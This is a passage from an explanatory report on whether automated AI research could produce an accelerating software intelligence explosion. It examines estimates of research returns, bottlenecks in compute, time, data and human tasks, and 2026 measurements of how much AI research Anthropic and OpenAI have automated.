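The assumption that L = C × A is convenient but crude, because it treats more researchers as equivalent to better ones. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects that it implies some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Ord calls the model's result a "labour explosion" rather than an intelligence explosion, because the AI researchers become more numerous but no cleverer. If they could also make themselves cleverer, progress might be faster than the model implies.

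### Two cases

Under these assumptions, each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. Suppose λ is 0.6 and the first doubling takes six months.

If β is 0.5, r is 1.2 and the acceleration is self-sustaining, but it is quite gentle for the first few years. Each doubling takes about 7 per cent less time than the last, so the second takes 5.6 months, the third 5.2 and the eleventh 3. Ten doublings, which raise efficiency about a thousandfold, take 3.7 years, compared with five years at a constant pace. The equation gives infinite efficiency after seven and a half years, so it must stop being accurate before then.

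If β is 0.75, r is 0.8, so each doubling takes about 11 per cent longer than the last. The second takes 6.7 months, the third 7.4 and the eleventh 17, and the thousandfold gain takes a little over eight years. Yet a feedback loop too weak to accelerate progress can still keep it going for much longer than it would otherwise last. With a fixed human workforce that also needed six months for the first doubling, each doubling would take 68 per cent longer than the last, and the same thousandfold gain would take about 130 years.

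The value of λ also affects how quickly doubling times change, even when r stays the same. Forethought gives examples that ignore stepping on toes, which amounts to setting λ at 1, and that start with a doubling time of one month. With r at 0.7, the following doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so efficiency still rises about thirtyfold in the first year. With r at 3, each doubling takes 63 per cent as long as the last, and the fifth takes less than five days. If λ were 0.6 in the second example, each doubling would take 76 per cent as long as the last, so progress would still accelerate, but the doubling time would shrink more slowly.

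### Why an explosion is not unquestionable

In both of the cases above, AI systems keep producing better AI systems, as Good expected, but progress accelerates in only one of them.

Forethought illustrates the same point without exponents. Imagine one AI researcher that writes one paper a month. After two papers, its software is twice as efficient, so the same hardware can run two AI researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two will need three months. If the one after that takes 18 papers, four AI researchers will need four and a half months. Each doubling takes longer than the last, even though twice as many AI researchers are working on it.

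If the second doubling instead takes only three papers, and the number rises by half each time, the pair will finish it in a month and a half, and each later doubling will take three-quarters as long as the one before. Ideas get harder to find in both versions. Progress speeds up if each doubling takes less than twice as many papers as the one before, and slows down if it takes more than twice as many.

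Good's conclusion therefore follows only if research ability also rises faster than the remaining problems get harder. This may well be true, but showing it requires evidence.

### Diminishing returns outside AI

The best-known evidence comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) by Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb. They compared how fast technologies improved with the research effort behind them, usually measured as research spending divided by the wages of skilled workers. In every area they studied, research effort had risen much faster than the rate of improvement.

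By one estimate, research effort across the American economy has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while productivity growth has not risen. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses a corresponding growth rate for research effort of 4.3 per cent a year between 1930 and 2015. Research to improve corn and soybean seeds rose more than twentyfold between 1969 and 2009, but yields grew no faster. Medical research effort rose about ninefold between 1970 and the mid-2010s, while the number of new drugs approved each year less than doubled.

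The most famous example from Bloom and his co-authors is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. They found that by 2014 this doubling required more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

Ideas were becoming harder to find in all of these fields, but r varied widely between them. For the whole economy, Bloom and his co-authors' central estimate implies an r of about 0.3, if λ is 1. For chips, the number of researchers rose 18-fold, or about four doublings, while the number of transistors doubled more than 20 times. Dividing the transistor doublings by the researcher doublings gives an r of about 5. Forethought cites similar estimates for computing hardware.

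Moore's law therefore shows that r can be well above 1 even while research effort rises steeply. It also shows that a high r is not enough for acceleration. Chip research needed ever more people, and better chips did not supply them. If chips had done all the work of designing and making the next chips, the same r would have implied rapidly accelerating progress.

These estimates are less certain than they look. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) reanalysed US economic data from 1948 to 2014. Productivity fell between 1976 and 1983, but over the whole period it rose along with research effort, with a correlation of 0.974. This makes it hard to tell whether research caused the growth or the two just rose together. For separating λ from β, the 66 years of data gave only about as much information as three independent observations. Erdil and colleagues could not rule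 out, at the usual level of statistical significance, that research effort had no effect on productivity.

Erdil and colleagues reasonably do not conclude that research does nothing. But an r of 0.3 for the economy depends heavily on the assumption that Bloom and his co-authors counted the right kind of research. They knew about this problem, and gave up on studying the falling price of light, for example, because they could not work out how much of the research on generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs to include.

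### Estimates for software

We can learn little about AI software from an r for the whole economy, because r varies so much between fields. Erdil and colleagues also estimated r for several kinds of software. Their best data come from Stockfish, a chess program that volunteers have been improving since 2013. They measured its efficiency by converting gains in playing strength into the extra computing time that would have had the same effect. They measured research effort by the number of tests the project ran each day to see whether proposed changes helped.

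The Stockfish estimates, based on 255 data points, are 0.39 for λ and 0.48 for β, which gives an r of 0.83. The standard error is 0.15, so the 95 per cent range is roughly 0.5 to 1.1. Stockfish is the only case in the study with enough data to show that research effort affected progress. Because the estimate of r is below 1, it suggests that progress would slow if Stockfish did its own research, but the range extends above 1, so acceleration is still possible.

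For four other fields, Erdil and colleagues had only an average rate of progress over several years. They counted the people who had published papers on each subject and used Bayesian statistics, which starts with a broad range of plausible values and narrows it using the data. Reinforcement learning, in the table below, trains AI systems by trial and error. SAT solvers are programs that check whether a logical formula can be true, and linear programming finds the best way to allocate resources within fixed limits.

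| Field | Period | Time for efficiency to double | Central estimate of r | 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 2012–2022 | 9 months | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 2015–2019 | 11 months | 1.6 | 0.5–3.7 |
| SAT solvers | 1997–2018 | 2 years | 3.5 | 1.3–6.9 |
| Linear programming | 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 1.1 | 0.2–3.1 |

SAT solvers improved much more slowly than computer vision but have a higher r, because the number of researchers working on them also grew more slowly. However, the figure for solver progress is very rough. Erdil and colleagues got it by combining Moore's law with a remark in another paper that better algorithms had contributed at least as much as better hardware.

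Eth and Davidson drew on these results for Forethought's estimate. They gave most weight to computer vision and added a rough calculation for algorithms in general. The typical family of algorithms became 28 per cent more efficient each year on large problems, while the number of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7 per cent a year, which suggests an r of 4. They argued that the published figures were too low for AI, because most of them leave out improvements made after the main training run, such as fine-tuning, and they do not fully count new abilities. They judged that each omission could raise r by up to a factor of two. Their best guess for r was between 1 and 4, or between 0.5 and 2 after correcting for fixed computing power.

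In 2025, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill of the research organisation Epoch AI estimated an r of 1.9 for language models (range 1.1 to 3.2) and 1.3 for computer vision (range 0.7 to 2.1). These estimates use the number of published papers as the measure of research effort. They also measured research effort by OpenAI's staff and computing power between 2022 and 2025. Those inputs grew much faster than the number of papers, and the resulting r was just under 1.

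More recent estimates are also close to 1. Cunningham and colleagues put r at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs had both been roughly tripling every year. Tadepalli compares the growth of AI efficiency, about 2.5-fold a year, with the growth of staff at leading AI companies, about 2.4-fold a year. This gives an r of 1.07, with a 95 per cent range of 0.45 to 2.52. Tadepalli also drew values at random from the plausible ranges for both growth rates, and 56 per cent of the draws gave an r above 1.

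Most of these ranges include values on both sides of the threshold, so the evidence does not settle whether AI research would accelerate. The central estimates suggest that any acceleration would begin gradually. With an r of 1.07 and λ between 0.6 and 1, each doubling would take only 3 to 4 per cent less time than the last.

The agreement between the estimates is also weaker evidence than it seems. Eth and Davidson reused figures from Erdil and colleagues, and several later studies relied on the same analysis of language models from 2012 to 2023. If that analysis is wrong, several estimates of r are wrong in the same direction.

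### How the estimates could be wrong

Most of the estimates come from dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. This is exact only when both have grown steadily for a long time. For Stockfish, where Erdil and colleagues could compare methods, simple division gave an r of 2.4, almost three times their more careful estimate. An error that large could move any of the recent estimates for AI across the threshold. Tadepalli's two growth rates also come from different periods, since the staff figures begin in late 2022 and the main efficiency figures in April 2024.

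Counting people or papers is a poor way to measure research effort. Language models have benefited from ideas developed elsewhere, including computer vision and university research. If effort in those areas grew more slowly than the staff of AI companies, counting staff overstates the growth of research effort, and r should be higher. The same is true if companies that expanded quickly had to hire less able researchers. But researchers also had far more computing power for their experiments each year, which a count of people leaves out. Including it raises the growth of research effort and lowers r. Cause and effect are also hard to separate, because more researchers can speed up progress and rapid progress can attract more researchers.

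Most studies of efficiency measure the cost of training a model, but the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on the cost of running a trained one. Chan and colleagues point out that nobody knows whether the returns to research are similar for the two. Tadepalli therefore gives most weight to the falling cost of running models that reach a fixed score on graduate-level science questions. That cost fell about 3.2-fold a year after adjusting for cheaper hardware, but the figure comes from a small number of models over about a year and a half.

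A more serious doubt is whether researchers' work caused the measured gains. According to Cunningham and colleagues, much of the progress in AI algorithms has come from methods that help large models much more than small ones. Such methods become valuable only as companies use more computing power. One of the studies that Tadepalli draws on retrained older kinds of language model with and without particular innovations. It accounted for an almost 7,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, but only a factor of about 2.6 was independent of the model's scale. If only this part counted, efficiency would have grown by about 9 per cent a year, and r would be about 0.1.

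That figure is probably too pessimistic. Cunningham and colleagues mention that researchers may have found methods that work at large scale because their companies were building larger models, and that they might have found other methods if computing power had been fixed. On the other hand, Eth and Davidson suggest that every increase in scale gave researchers a new set of easy ideas to find. With fixed computing power, that supply would end, and β would be higher than the historical record implies.

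Some of the gains may also come from better training data rather than better algorithms. Filtering poor text out of a training set gives a large improvement once, and repeating it gives little more. Cunningham and colleagues think the data used later in training might be easier to keep improving, perhaps with AI's help. If AI systems can produce useful data, better data would be part of the feedback loop. If the data must come from people or from experience in the world, it would be an outside input, and r would overstate what AI research could achieve alone.

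Finally, λ and β may not stay constant. In the data, research effort grew at most a few-fold a year, but automation might increase it a hundredfold within months or years. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* considers a model in which a fast-growing AI workforce takes on the most easily divided tasks first. The remaining tasks are harder to divide, so λ falls as the workforce grows.

### Approaching the limits

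Whatever r is now, it cannot stay above 1 forever. For a fixed amount of hardware there must be a best possible software, and r must fall towards zero as researchers approach it. Some parts of an AI system are already close to their limits. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of low-level code that uses a chip at 50 per cent of its maximum efficiency, which can become at most twice as efficient. Other algorithms have improved by orders of magnitude and may have much further to go.

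Burtsev shows that in a model with a fixed limit, the feedback loop's reproduction number may be above 1 for a while but falls below 1 before the limit is reached. Acceleration is then temporary, unless a new approach to AI raises the limit.

The phase could still last long enough to matter a lot. Forethought sees no good reason for the limit to be only slightly above the level of the first AI systems that can do all AI research. People differ widely in ability, which suggests that human intelligence is not close to a ceiling. Companies will also probably train such systems with far more computation than a human brain performs before adulthood, so there should be room to make training more efficient. This is a reasonable argument for expecting large further gains, but not for expecting progress to keep accelerating throughout them. In the accelerating case above, progress would stop speeding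 up once β rose from 0.5 to 0.6, which could happen long before software reached any physical limit.

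## Computing power, time and human tasks as limits on the loop

The equation behind these estimates of r has a single input, research labour. But AI research also needs chips for testing ideas, data for training models and time for training runs to finish, and people still do part of the work. If any one of these stays scarce, a company could have millions of AI systems doing research and still progress only a little faster than before.

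### How a slow step limits the whole

The computer engineer Gene Amdahl made the basic point about computers in 1967, and Duraisamy (2025), in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, applies it to science. If a fraction f of the work becomes S times faster and the rest stays as it was, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

1 / (1 − f + f/S)

If AI makes the tasks that take up a fraction f of a project's time S times faster, the whole project speeds up by at most a factor of 1/(1 − f), however large S becomes. Suppose a project takes ten months, one of which is spent waiting for a training run. If AI did everything else instantly, the project would still take a month, so the gain is at most tenfold. If the waiting takes five of the ten months, the gain is at most twofold.

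| Share of the work that stays slow | Gain if the rest is 10 times faster | Gain if the rest is 100 times faster | Gain if the rest is instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

The formula assumes that every project needs the same slow steps, however fast the other steps become. Researchers with plenty of AI labour might reorganise their work to need fewer slow steps. Much of the dispute about bottlenecks is over how far they could do this.

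Economists call two inputs substitutes if plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other, and complements if it cannot. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures this as the percentage by which a cost-minimising company raises the ratio of one input to another when the relative price of the first falls by 1 per cent. Inputs are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if below 1. At zero, a company needs them in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes.

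Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use a standard formula to combine computing power K and labour L into research effort F:

F = [γ K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − γ) L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here γ is the weight on computing power. Suppose γ is one half, K and L both start at 1, and AI then multiplies labour by 100 while computing power stays fixed. Research effort rises about 30-fold if σ is 2 and tenfold if σ is 1, where the formula becomes K^γ L^(1−γ). If σ is 0.5, research effort slightly less than doubles, and even infinite labour would only double it.

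If σ is above 1, progress still accelerates when r is above 1. If σ is below 1 and computing power is fixed, research effort cannot grow past a limit, and progress can keep accelerating only if ideas become easier to find as technology advances. But if ideas did become easier to find, a fixed team of human researchers could have set off an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu reasonably find implausible.

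### Computing power for experiments

Experimental compute is the computing power that researchers use to test ideas. It excludes the compute used for a model's final training run and for serving users. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, and final training runs took the other 10 per cent. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) lists a shortage of experimental compute among the strongest objections to an intelligence explosion driven by software alone.

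Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They assembled 27 yearly observations of staff numbers, wages, computing power and the price of renting AI chips. As chips became cheaper relative to wages, the companies used more computing power per employee, and the strength of that response gives σ. The estimate was 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, so computing power and labour looked like strong substitutes.

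They then tried a version in which researchers need experiments close in size to the largest current models, rather than raw computing power. This gave a σ of −0.10 (standard error 0.18). A negative σ makes no economic sense, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra researchers would achieve nothing without extra experiments.

The two versions differ because the price of computation fell while the price of a large experiment rose. Chips became much cheaper relative to wages, and companies bought so many more that computing power took a growing share of their research costs, as expected if computing power and researchers are substitutes. But the largest models grew faster than chips became cheaper, so the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. If researchers need such experiments, companies spent a growing share of their budgets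 on something that was becoming relatively more expensive, as expected if experiments and researchers are complements.

The data cannot settle which version is right. Whitfill and Wu did not know how much computing power each company used for research, so they took a press report that OpenAI had spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company and year. In the second version, this assumption fixes the number of large experiments, and they warn that it could make the estimate badly wrong. The ratio is also hard to reconcile with the 90 per cent figure for experiments, which is for the same company and year. A different constant ratio would not change σ, but a ratio that shifted over the decade would.

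Ho and Whitfill had a simpler way to correct their estimates of r for fixed computing power. They took the middle case, in which σ is 1. If companies spend their money sensibly, the elasticity of research effort with respect to each input then equals that input's share of the cost. They put computing power's share at 59 to 75 per cent, or about two-thirds. Adding 1 per cent more labour alone therefore raises research effort by only a third of a per cent, and

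corrected r = (1 − computing power's share of costs) × λ/β

This divides every estimate by three. Their r of 1.9 for language models falls to about 0.6, and 1.3 for computer vision falls to about 0.4. Even the top of the range for language models, 3.2, falls to just above 1. Eth and Davidson made their own correction, which only halved their estimates.

If Ho and Whitfill are right, software progress would slow down after full automation unless companies kept adding chips. But cost shares measure the effect of small changes to the present mix of chips and researchers, while automation might increase research labour a thousandfold. For a change that large, their correction is too large if σ is above 1 and too small if σ is below 1. If σ is 0.5 and computing power makes up two-thirds of costs, even unlimited labour would raise research effort by only 50%.

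More efficient algorithms let a company run more experiments on the same chips if the experiments can stay the same size. But these algorithms also let the company train a stronger model on those chips, and if experiments have to scale up with that model, the company can run no more of them than before.

Extrapolating from small experiments is more promising. If researchers can predict how a method will work in a full-sized model from a test a thousandth of the size, they can run a thousand times as many tests. Whitfill and Wu point out that a fixed reduction in experiment size speeds up progress without affecting whether it accelerates. For progress to accelerate, AI researchers would have to keep getting better at extrapolation, so that the number of useful experiments kept rising. They could also design experiments more carefully and skip unpromising ones. Chan and colleagues note that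 researchers already extrapolate from very small runs, and think more research could improve the technique. They regard the evidence on computing power as mixed.

### Gains that depend on scale

Much of the evidence that better algorithms help mainly on large numbers of chips comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025). A revised version lowers its estimate of the total efficiency gain between 2012 and 2023 from almost 7,000-fold to about 3,360-fold. The statistical analysis behind several estimates of r had put the gain at 22,000-fold.

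At small scale, all the innovations that Gundlach and colleagues tested made training only 7.9 times as efficient when combined. Multiplying their separate gains gives a factor of 21.7, so the innovations partly duplicated one another.

The largest gain came from replacing LSTMs, networks that read a text one word after another, with transformers, the design behind today's language models. A transformer needed about an eighth of the computation an LSTM did to reach a modest level of accuracy, and about a twenty-ninth to reach a higher one. Extrapolating to the amount of computation used in 2023, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that switching to early transformers reduced the computation needed by a factor of 352. Another factor of 3.7 came from better balancing a model's size against the amount of text it learns from, which DeepMind researchers worked out in 2022. Counted in doublings, these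 two changes account for 88 per cent of the total gain.

When gains depend on scale, the measured rate of progress also depends on which older model serves as the baseline. Suppose a company trains the same type of modern transformer every year with a growing budget, without inventing anything new. Its models become 63 per cent more efficient each year compared with an LSTM, because the gap widens with scale, but do not improve compared with a plain transformer. An estimate of r that uses an old type of model as the baseline could therefore credit researchers with gains that came from the larger budget.

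Scale also affects the search for new methods. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives the example of a method that doubles efficiency in a training run of about 10^15 operations but increases it a thousandfold at 10^25. Researchers who tested it only at the smaller scale would see little reason to pursue it. Some methods might make small models worse and large ones better.

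Small experiments are more useful than this suggests. Gundlach and colleagues could see the transformer's advantage growing with scale, even though the largest one they trained had 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), compared with 1.5 billion in the largest version of GPT-2. An AI researcher could look for the same pattern in a new method without a full-sized training run.

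But extrapolation can also go wrong. In 2020 OpenAI researchers used small runs to estimate how to divide a larger computing budget between bigger models and more text, and they recommended too little text. The mistake came partly from the small size of their models, and DeepMind corrected it two years later. The same caution applies to Gundlach and colleagues' own figures for 2023, which depend heavily on how fast LSTMs would have improved at sizes the team did not test.

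They also did not test changes in training data, or newer methods for training models to reason at length. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, most software progress might come from better data. The finding about scale is therefore strongest for the architecture of language models up to 2023.

### Work that takes time

More chips would let researchers run more experiments at once, but many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones. Jones's equation doesn't account for this wait. With λ at 0.6, it implies that a million times as many researchers would make progress about 4,000 times as fast. They would complete a year's work in a little over two hours, even though training one of the largest models can take three months or more.

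Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, gives the example of a factory that makes robots. No number of extra engineers could double its productivity in the next ten minutes, because they would have to find possible improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over. A good simulator of the production line would let them test many changes at once, but someone would first have to build it.

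Trammell calls such tools parallelisation technology, which includes anything that helps researchers divide a problem, work on the parts simultaneously and combine the results. At any moment, the available tools allow only a certain number of researchers to contribute, and any more add nothing. λ does not capture this limit, because it makes each doubling of researchers less useful than a doubling of speed but never useless.

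Progress after automation then depends on how quickly the tools improve. If they keep up with the growing number of AI researchers, the usual models still hold. If they improve more slowly than that but faster than the technology itself, progress still accelerates, though less sharply. If they improve only fast enough to support steady exponential growth, automation may raise the rate of progress once without making it accelerate indefinitely. In this model, an explosion still requires an r above 1, but that alone is no longer enough.

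AI researchers should be easier to organise than human ones. A company can start a new copy with the same knowledge as the others, and the copies can share code and experimental records without years of training. Trammell expects that this will let far more of them work together before they reach a new limit. But the copies also tend to make the same mistakes. A hundred copies of Einstein might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than Einstein and Niels Bohr together.

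Nobody has measured where the limit lies. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger teams of AI agents the same task, such as making a small language model cheaper to train, and seeing when additional agents stop helping. He still thinks automated research will probably produce a technological explosion, but he objects to forecasting its timing from r alone.

Chan and colleagues point out that companies can avoid some of the waiting by repeatedly improving a model through further training after the main run, without starting over. More efficient methods also shorten the run needed to reach a given level of ability. Each turn of the loop could then take weeks rather than months, but it is unclear how much a company can improve one model before it needs a new one.

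### Data

Language models have learned mainly from internet text and human-written examples. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that after 2028, internet text will grow too slowly to sustain even the current pace of progress. Human-written examples may also become less useful as AI systems surpass the people who write them.

In mathematics and programming, developers have found a way around this. A model makes many attempts at a problem, a program checks them, and the model learns from the ones that succeed. AI research suits this approach better than most fields because an agent can change a training method, run it and measure the result. In biology, checking an attempt may require a slow and expensive laboratory experiment.

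Better algorithms can also help by learning more from the same text. Cunningham and colleagues cite an analysis that attributes most past algorithmic progress to improvements of this kind. A shortage of data therefore looks less likely to stop AI research than a shortage of chips. But a company that replaces human data with experience from millions of trial runs may need more chips to supply the computing power.

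### Tasks that stay with people

Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, treats research as a large set of tasks, some of which machines do. Progress depends on an average of the task results that gives weak results more weight than strong ones. In his main example, the tasks are complements, with an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.5, and machines account for a third of research spending.

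If machines became infinitely good at the tasks they already do, a third of the burden would disappear and research would be 1.5 times as fast. The laboratory could then move the money it spent on those tasks to the remaining ones, speeding up research by another factor of 1.5, for a total of 2.25. This is more than Amdahl's formula would allow, because the laboratory can put more resources into the slow steps. In practice AI would replace only some of the machines. If half of the machine tasks involve microscopes, particle accelerators and other equipment that AI cannot improve, the total speedup falls to a factor of 1.44.

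Much larger gains require AI to take over tasks from people. The table gives Benjamin Jones's upper limits when machines are infinitely good at everything they do:

| Share of today's human research tasks that machines take over | Maximum speed-up |
|---|---|
| None | 2.25 |
| 25% | 4 |
| 50% | 9 |
| 90% | 225 |

The number of tasks AI can do therefore matters more than how well it does them. In this example, a tenfold acceleration is impossible until AI takes over slightly more than half of the human tasks.

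The evidence for a σ of about 0.5 comes from an earlier study of scientific and technological fields by Jones and Mohammad Ahmadpoor, which compared teams whose members differed in ability. The study measures how well one person can make up for another's weaknesses, and machines may combine with people differently. But there are everyday signs of strong bottlenecks. Jones remarks that a computer can do in a minute a statistical calculation that would take a lifetime by hand, yet economics has not advanced nearly as fast.

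Software may have fewer bottlenecks than other fields. Oettl argues in *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth* (2026) that AI can carry out almost every stage of software development, including testing, without acting in the physical world. Jones likewise names software design as a field where nearly all the work is thinking. That is true of much ordinary programming but less so of AI research, where digital tests can be slow and expensive. Ho and Whitfill estimate that computing power accounts for about two-thirds of AI research costs.

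People who expect rapid acceleration reply that the list of human tasks will shrink. If AI halved the remaining human share every year, the limit in Jones's example would quadruple every year. Some bottleneck would always remain, but it would get smaller each time. Chan and colleagues cite a theoretical model in which fast enough automation of both software and hardware research leads to an explosion despite such bottlenecks.

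That model gives the conditions for an explosion, but nobody has the data to tell whether AI research meets them. AI will probably help most where a computer can check the answer easily, such as making existing models run faster, and least where checking takes a large experiment, such as designing a new architecture. Cunningham and colleagues expect this to cause spurts of growth that stall when the part AI helps less becomes the bottleneck. New tools can also create new work for people. In a discussion of Jones's paper, the economist Bronwyn Hall observed that computers transformed many tasks in particle physics, but people still do a large share of the important ones.

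### Spinning and weaving

The cotton industry hit a series of bottlenecks in the eighteenth century. John Kay's flying shuttle, patented in 1733, let weavers work faster, and spinners then struggled to supply enough yarn. James Hargreaves's spinning jenny, Richard Arkwright's water frame and Samuel Crompton's mule ended that shortage between the 1760s and the 1780s. The textile historian Harold Catling estimated that an Indian hand spinner needed more than 50,000 hours to spin 100 pounds of cotton, while workers with powered mules in the 1790s needed about 300.

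Weaving was now the slow step. Edmund Cartwright patented a power loom in 1785 after a conversation about who would weave all the yarn from Arkwright's machines. It worked badly, and for years workers had to keep stopping power looms to coat the threads with strengthening paste. Britain had only about 2,400 power looms in 1813, but about 100,000 twenty years later. In the meantime, manufacturers hired more handloom weavers. The statistician George Henry Wood estimated that their number in cotton reached about 240,000 in 1820, before falling to 43,000 by 1850.

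People removed each of these bottlenecks, with help from machines. Cheap yarn made a better loom worth inventing, and in 1822 Richard Roberts, who had once worked for Maudslay, used precise machine tools to build a reliable iron loom. But a spinning mule could not work on designing a loom. If an AI system speeds up programming until choosing experiments becomes the slow step, it can be set to work on that step too. There would be no need to wait decades for an inventor like Cartwright or Roberts, provided that more thinking can speed up the slow step.

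More thinking does not by itself produce more chips. While weaving remained slow, cotton manufacturers could expand by hiring more weavers, and AI companies can similarly expand by buying more chips. If chips were the only bottleneck left, research effort would grow about as fast as the chip supply. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the stock of AI computing power has grown about 3.3-fold a year. Growth in research effort at that rate would support very fast progress, but progress would not accelerate unless AI also made the chip supply grow faster.

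## How much AI research AI does now

No company has automated all of its AI research. People at the leading companies still choose what to work on and decide which results to trust, but AI systems do much of the work in between. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI published unusually detailed figures on how much of the work AI does. The companies chose what to measure and release, so any outside evidence is especially valuable.

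### Code

The most quoted figure is the share of code that AI writes. Anthropic reported in June that its AI model, Claude, had written more than 80 per cent of the code the company added to its codebase in May 2026. The rest includes lines that ordinary software generated, so people typed less than a fifth by hand. Claude's share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic released the coding tool Claude Code. The typical engineer was also adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024, after four years in which the amount had stayed constant.

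Such percentages can mean different things at different companies. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has said that AI writes 80 per cent of the company's code. The Next Web's *OpenAI president says AI is now writing 80% of the company’s code* points out that this could mean that AI writes 80 per cent of the lines, or that it plays some part in 80 per cent of the coding. The second meaning would include work in which an engineer wrote fifty lines and let a tool finish one more.

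Even a careful count of lines of code overstates progress. Anthropic says that the eightfold rise almost certainly exaggerates the gain in productivity. In an October 2025 post, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, guessed that engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90 per cent of their code, because AI lets them easily produce a lot of code of very little value. In April 2026, for example, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one type of error at Anthropic a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. But Anthropic says that nobody would otherwise have done it, so the fixes were presumably worth less to the company than four years of an engineer's time.

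More code also creates more work for the people who check it. Anthropic says that human code review has become a bottleneck, as Amdahl's formula would predict. It now has Claude review every proposed change as well. In a test on old code, the company found that Claude would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its website.

### How much of the work agents do

In September Anthropic published a broader measure in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The Chinese news site IT之家 (2026) describes the method in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*. Anthropic collected about 15,000 model-development tasks from its July 2026 work records, internal messages and other documents, and sorted them into several hundred categories. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated AI's part in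 it. The ratings use a scale from Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement to work that AI does alone.

By this measure, Claude led about 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August. "Led" means that it could do most of a task from general instructions while people only supervised. Claude was at least a collaborator in over 90 per cent of the work, but did none of it entirely alone. IT之家 gives a figure of under 1 per cent for February, while Chan and colleagues date the rise from 1 to 26 per cent to between March and August, so by either account the rise took about half a year.

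The 26 per cent figure is Claude's estimate of its own role, which is an obvious weakness. It is also a share of the work rather than of the progress. By Amdahl's formula, if that 26 per cent took no time and the rest took as long as before, research would be only 1.35 times as fast. Claude's help with the remaining tasks would increase this speedup by an unknown amount.

OpenAI has focused on how much its researchers use AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), by mid-August its median researcher was using more than $600 of AI computation a day at the prices customers pay, and the heaviest tenth used more than $7,000. The median was close to zero in February and about $150 in June, according to Willison's (2026) description of OpenAI's chart. Willison guesses that a jump in late July came when staff gained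 access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra.

OpenAI's agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work, up from less than one before June. OpenAI also announced in July that the share of its research computing power used to run coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months, according to Cunningham and colleagues. That rise partly reflects a small starting share, which must have been below 1 per cent because no share can exceed 100 per cent.

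These figures measure the inputs to research, and an agent may accomplish much more or much less in eight hours than a person does. OpenAI also found that agents' work on code, technical help and monitoring of training runs grew, but high-level planning remained a minimal part of what they wrote. Agents succeeded more often in July than in January, but people had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

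OpenAI researchers who run experiments ran more of them per person in August than in any other month since tracking began in January 2025. They also had much more computing power, so AI may not account for all of the increase. OpenAI says it has met its goal of building an automated research "intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

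### Tests of research ability

AI does best when a computer can score each attempt. Anthropic gives every new model the code for training a small AI system and asks it to make the code run faster. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast, and in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. These speed-ups depend heavily on how inefficient the original code is, and Anthropic warns against treating them as speed-ups of real training.

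In another test, Claude agents worked on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. The score was how much of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23 per cent of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97 per cent in a total of 800 hours of work, using about $18,000 of computing power. They designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and the scoring, and their method did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

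AI's ability to choose the right experiment is harder to test. Anthropic picked 129 moments from records of its researchers' work with Claude at which a researcher had pursued an unproductive direction. It showed several models the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the work had turned out, judged whether the model's suggestion was better than the researcher's choice. The suggestion from Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, was judged better 51 per cent of the time. For Mythos Preview, in April 2026, the figure was 64 per cent.

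The 64 per cent win rate comes only from moments when the researchers had gone wrong. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a strong choice, the models won only about 20 per cent of the time. If the two kinds of moment were equally common, a model with these scores would beat the researcher about 42 per cent of the time. The test shows that newer models choose better than older ones, but not that they have better research judgement than people.

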